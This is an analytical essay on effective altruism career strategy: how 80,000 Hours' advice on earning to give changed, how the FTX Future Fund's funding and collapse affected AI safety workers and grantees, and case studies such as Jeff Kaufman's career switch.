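Others in the movement thought the correction went too far. Hurford, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, suggested that the right share of people earning to give was closer to 50% and might be as high as 80%. One of his reasons was that each person working at an effective altruism organisation created room for a large amount of donations. MacAskill himself soon pointed out that only 10% of the people at an effective altruism conference planned to earn to give in the long term, below the 15% he had suggested. He also thought it would be precarious for the movement's own community-building work to depend on one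 donor or a handful.

No study has followed the graduates who read the early advice to earn to give, so nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have gone into AI safety. The immediate loss was probably small, because the field had only a few dozen full-time workers as late as 2017 and someone choosing a career in 2012 had almost no safety jobs to turn down. The loss could have grown since then, and in such a small field even ten missing experienced researchers would matter. A graduate who had started research in 2013 would now have more than a decade of experience, which is what safety employers most often say they can't find.

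### From a shortage of people to a shortage of jobs

After 2015, 80,000 Hours increasingly stressed the need for people. In its 2017 and 2018 surveys, the typical leader valued a senior hire at $1 million or more, which strengthened the impression that organisations were desperate for staff. By 2019, applicants were complaining publicly about how hard it was to get a job at these organisations.

80,000 Hours still considered earning to give the best option for a substantial number of people, but some readers had also taken its new message too far. According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job*, a forum post about these frustrations, some people had concluded that 80,000 Hours thought earning to give was bad for almost everyone, or that the movement had no use for more money. This was most common among people who had never believed that effective altruism was mainly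 about donating.

80,000 Hours accepted that recommending extremely competitive jobs could discourage its readers, and said it wished it knew how to avoid this. It wanted long-standing readers to look beyond earning to give and new readers to learn that donating could do a surprising amount of good, but the same articles reached both groups.

The change in advice probably did more to increase competition for junior jobs than to relieve the shortage of senior staff, since most people who take advice from a careers website are early in their careers. But the evidence for this is mainly applicants' complaints. The movement was also growing, which would have brought in more applicants whatever 80,000 Hours recommended.

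Its page on earning to give, as it stood in September 2026, takes a middle position. 80,000 Hours doesn't think earning to give is typically the best way to have an impact, but thinks many people should at least consider it. It recommends the path most to people who:

- suit a well-paid job and know of no equally good opening in direct work
- want to gain skills in such a job and use them elsewhere later
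- are very unsure which problems matter most
- want to help a field that is shorter of money than of people

The last condition counts against earning to give for AI safety, at least for anyone with an offer from a safety employer. Parts of the page seem several years old, since it describes Bankman-Fried as charged with fraud, although a jury convicted him in 2023.

### How many people earn to give

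Nobody seems to have counted the people who earn to give for AI safety specifically. The 10% figure from 2015 comes from conference attendees, who were probably more committed than the rest of the movement. It also covers donors to every cause, including global health and animal welfare.

In Christopher Clay's more recent study of safety fellowship alumni, only 4.5% were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may be earning to give, and others may like the work or the pay. The figure excludes people who chose a well-paid career without applying for a fellowship, and they are the people the early advice could have kept out of research.

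### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund is the closest thing to an experiment on how a sudden increase in money affects the supply of safety workers, because the money arrived and disappeared for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

At its launch in February 2022, the fund aimed to hand out between $100 million and $1 billion within twelve months, according to Kahn's *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022). It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved the grants they recommended within 72 hours. Its open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and it funded 69 of them, or about 4%.

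By June the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). AI accounted for 76 of these, worth about $20 million. By September 1 the fund had awarded a total of $160 million. The EA Forum wiki entry *Future Fund* gives a lower figure, around $100 million, for grants made over the fund's whole life. The difference may be money the fund promised but never paid.

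This was a large increase for AI safety. If it had kept up the pace of its first six months, the fund would have given the field $64 million a year, about four-fifths of what the three main funds gave in 2023.

Even so, the fund judged that its open call for new projects had gone somewhat worse than expected. One forum commenter thought three weeks was too short for someone outside the movement with a full-time job to come up with a plan worth funding.

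### Who changed jobs because of it

Some people gave up paid work expecting this money. When FTX failed, one person in the movement offered sympathy to those who had quit their jobs to work on catastrophic risks and now had no funding. There is no count of these people, but in 2026 a forum commenter recalled that many had stopped earning to give in order to start AI safety organisations, and guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career sacrifices that they would regret without the fund.

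As a rough check on that guess, $32 million in grants would support about 210 people for one year at $150,000 each. The number of newcomers would be smaller if much of the money went to computing or to people already in the field, and larger if the grants mostly paid students. Others may have quit their jobs hoping for a grant they never received. The number could therefore be anywhere from a few dozen to a few hundred.

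Markus, a software developer, has given a detailed first-hand account. In January 2022, after more than 15 years as a developer, mostly in commercial work, he founded the Altruistic Agency to give technical help to effective altruism groups. With a grant from another fund, he helped around 45 organisations and individuals in six months, and he estimates that he saved the organisations at least 900 hours of work. He then began turning the agency into a formal nonprofit and moving from Amsterdam to Brussels. Someone with a Future Fund budget encouraged him to apply for enough money to hire a developer and a director of operations.

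The FTX collapse wiped out all of Markus's funding for the following year, as he explains in *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*. Belgian paperwork had delayed the payment, so he had nothing to return. He had taken up this work before the Future Fund launched, so the fund can't have caused his move. But it encouraged him to plan for a larger organisation, and he lost a year's progress when the money disappeared.

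Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD at Cambridge in the philosophy of computer science in October 2022, expecting $158,000 from the Future Fund for his fees and living costs. The money hadn't arrived when FTX went bankrupt. According to Reuters, his college gave him until January 31 to find another source, and he left the next day.

### Collapse, repayment and a higher bar

The team that ran the fund, including MacAskill, resigned in the week of the bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

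Grantees who had already received their money faced the risk of having to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments a company made in the 90 days before it filed, which is known as a clawback. In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and said it might sue those who refused. Mark Felger, a lawyer, told Reuters that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of the grantees he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

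One grantee believed, judging by the numbers in online groups, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each. This estimate may be too high, because by mid-June the fund had made only 119 grants of less than $50,000, across all kinds of recipients. However, the fund kept making grants for months afterwards, and organisations it supported may have passed some of the money on to students.

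Established organisations coped better than individuals such as students, who could not have returned a grant if they had already spent it on rent. Effective Ventures, the umbrella body that then included 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022, according to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, decided to return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC described the decision as straightforward because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap.

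The collapse also made replacement funding harder to find. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI safety while it decided how much to raise its standard for funding, and it later expected to end more existing grants than usual. People who had entered the field during the boom were competing for less money with those who had been there longer.

Forum users disagreed about how much Open Philanthropy should do for FTX's grantees. One urged it to spend considerably more over the following year. Another replied that a grant from FTX didn't prove a project was good, and that it might be better to give the staff of weaker projects about three months' money while they looked for other work. The second user accepted that doing this badly could discourage people from founding projects.

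Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers. If the average grant was $15,000, this helped about 50 people. The total leaves out support for organisations, and some people affected will have found work without applying for a grant.

80,000 Hours (2023) removed founding new projects from its list of priority careers, partly because there was less funding and partly because so many projects had recently started that another was likely to add less. It also became more sceptical of trying to get extremely rich to donate, and slightly reduced its emphasis on getting involved in effective altruism.

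The field kept growing after FTX collapsed. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month and public interest in AI soared, so the growth doesn't show how much lasting harm the loss of funding did, or how many of the fund's grantees were still in the field three years later. The episode does show that a large donor can change people's career plans within months, and that individuals and new organisations suffer most if the donor fails.

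### Careers that changed direction

Jeff Kaufman left Google for a nonprofit job in pandemic monitoring in 2022. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026) shows that he and his wife reported inflation-adjusted donations of $440,000 in their 2022 accounts and $77,000 in their 2024 accounts. Charities therefore lost more than $360,000 a year in donations when he changed jobs. This slightly overstates the loss if he did some of his later giving by taking lower pay, which he did for a while, at one point taking a 75% cut.

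Kaufman thinks the move was well worth it. He sees many projects that mainly need dedicated people to start them, and would like others to switch too. In 2018 he expected to switch in about 2028, but he did so roughly six years earlier.

Kaufman's finances also show how a well-paid career can support direct work. In 2025 he and his wife gave away $142,000, or 81% of their income, partly by drawing on savings. They could pay off their mortgage from savings and still have about $1 million. He calculates that this and the rent from their tenants would bring in roughly $100,000 a year before tax. Few people who have only worked for charities could take such risks with their income. But Kaufman works on pandemics rather than AI safety, and his accounts can't show what he would have achieved by leaving Google sooner.

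Brian Tomasik followed a similar path from Microsoft into research. Both men's choices are known partly because they write a great deal in public. Someone who planned to move into research but got used to the salary is unlikely to publish an essay about it, so documented careers will make earning to give look like a better route into direct work than it is.

Moves in the other direction are harder to trace. One forum user who was drawn to direct work decided it didn't suit their strengths and found an ordinary job they liked better. Their advice to others who lack the elite background many employers look for is to consider earning to give, make local friends who share their values, and treat direct work as a long-term aim.

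### The standing of donors and of people without safety jobs

Large donors can become hard to criticise. In the comments on the resignation letter by Beckstead and colleagues, someone from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that almost everyone they had asked about Bankman-Fried had told them to assume he lied more than most people. Those who shared concerns had seemed afraid that he would retaliate. Lightcone accepted Future Fund money anyway, partly because this would leave more for other groups and partly because it expected FTX's money to come with more freedom. Another commenter had left Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2018 with a group of early staff who had fallen out with him. This commenter said that leaders in the movement had heard about the problems.

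People shared these memories after the collapse, when everyone had reason to recall their doubts. The memories suggest that private warnings didn't spread well while so many organisations hoped for the same man's money, but they don't show that anyone knew about the fraud. Still, Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down an offer from the Future Fund after making its own checks, according to Kahn.

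The power to recommend grants also affected friendships. The Future Fund kept secret the names of most people it had given budgets for recommending grants. A commenter who supported this said that a former grantmaker had left the role partly because so many people tried to flatter them. In a movement where colleagues are often friends, anyone known to have money to give may start to wonder why people are being nice to them.

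The movement's advice has focused less on small donors since 2015, and some readers took the change to mean that their contribution no longer counted. There is no good measure of how common this feeling is or whether it leads people to stop donating.

Earning to give may still offer a role to people who can't get a safety job. One forum user wanted to work on preventing future AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, but guessed that only the most talented 10% to 20% of people could get a job or grant at the few organisations that study this. The user asked whether to earn $200,000 as a dentist and donate, or $150,000 as a software engineer at a mid-level AI company, with some chance of influencing its work. The one person who answered in detail recommended donating, because the most useful research might not be possible yet and the money could be saved until it was.

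It is unknown whether donating keeps people who earn to give interested in AI safety. The careers charity 80,000 Hours was very worried at first that people who meant to earn to give would not donate, but says it has since seen many of them keep to their plans. It gives no figures, and people who lost interest are less likely to have stayed in touch with it.

Money from AI companies will make small gifts look even smaller. A gift of $20,000 would equal about 0.003% of the new money, on the cautious estimate that Anthropic's founders and staff will give $645 million a year. But the gift's value depends on what it pays for. A donor with no ties to an AI company can support an evaluator that refuses money from the companies' employees, or a campaign that those employees would rather not fund.
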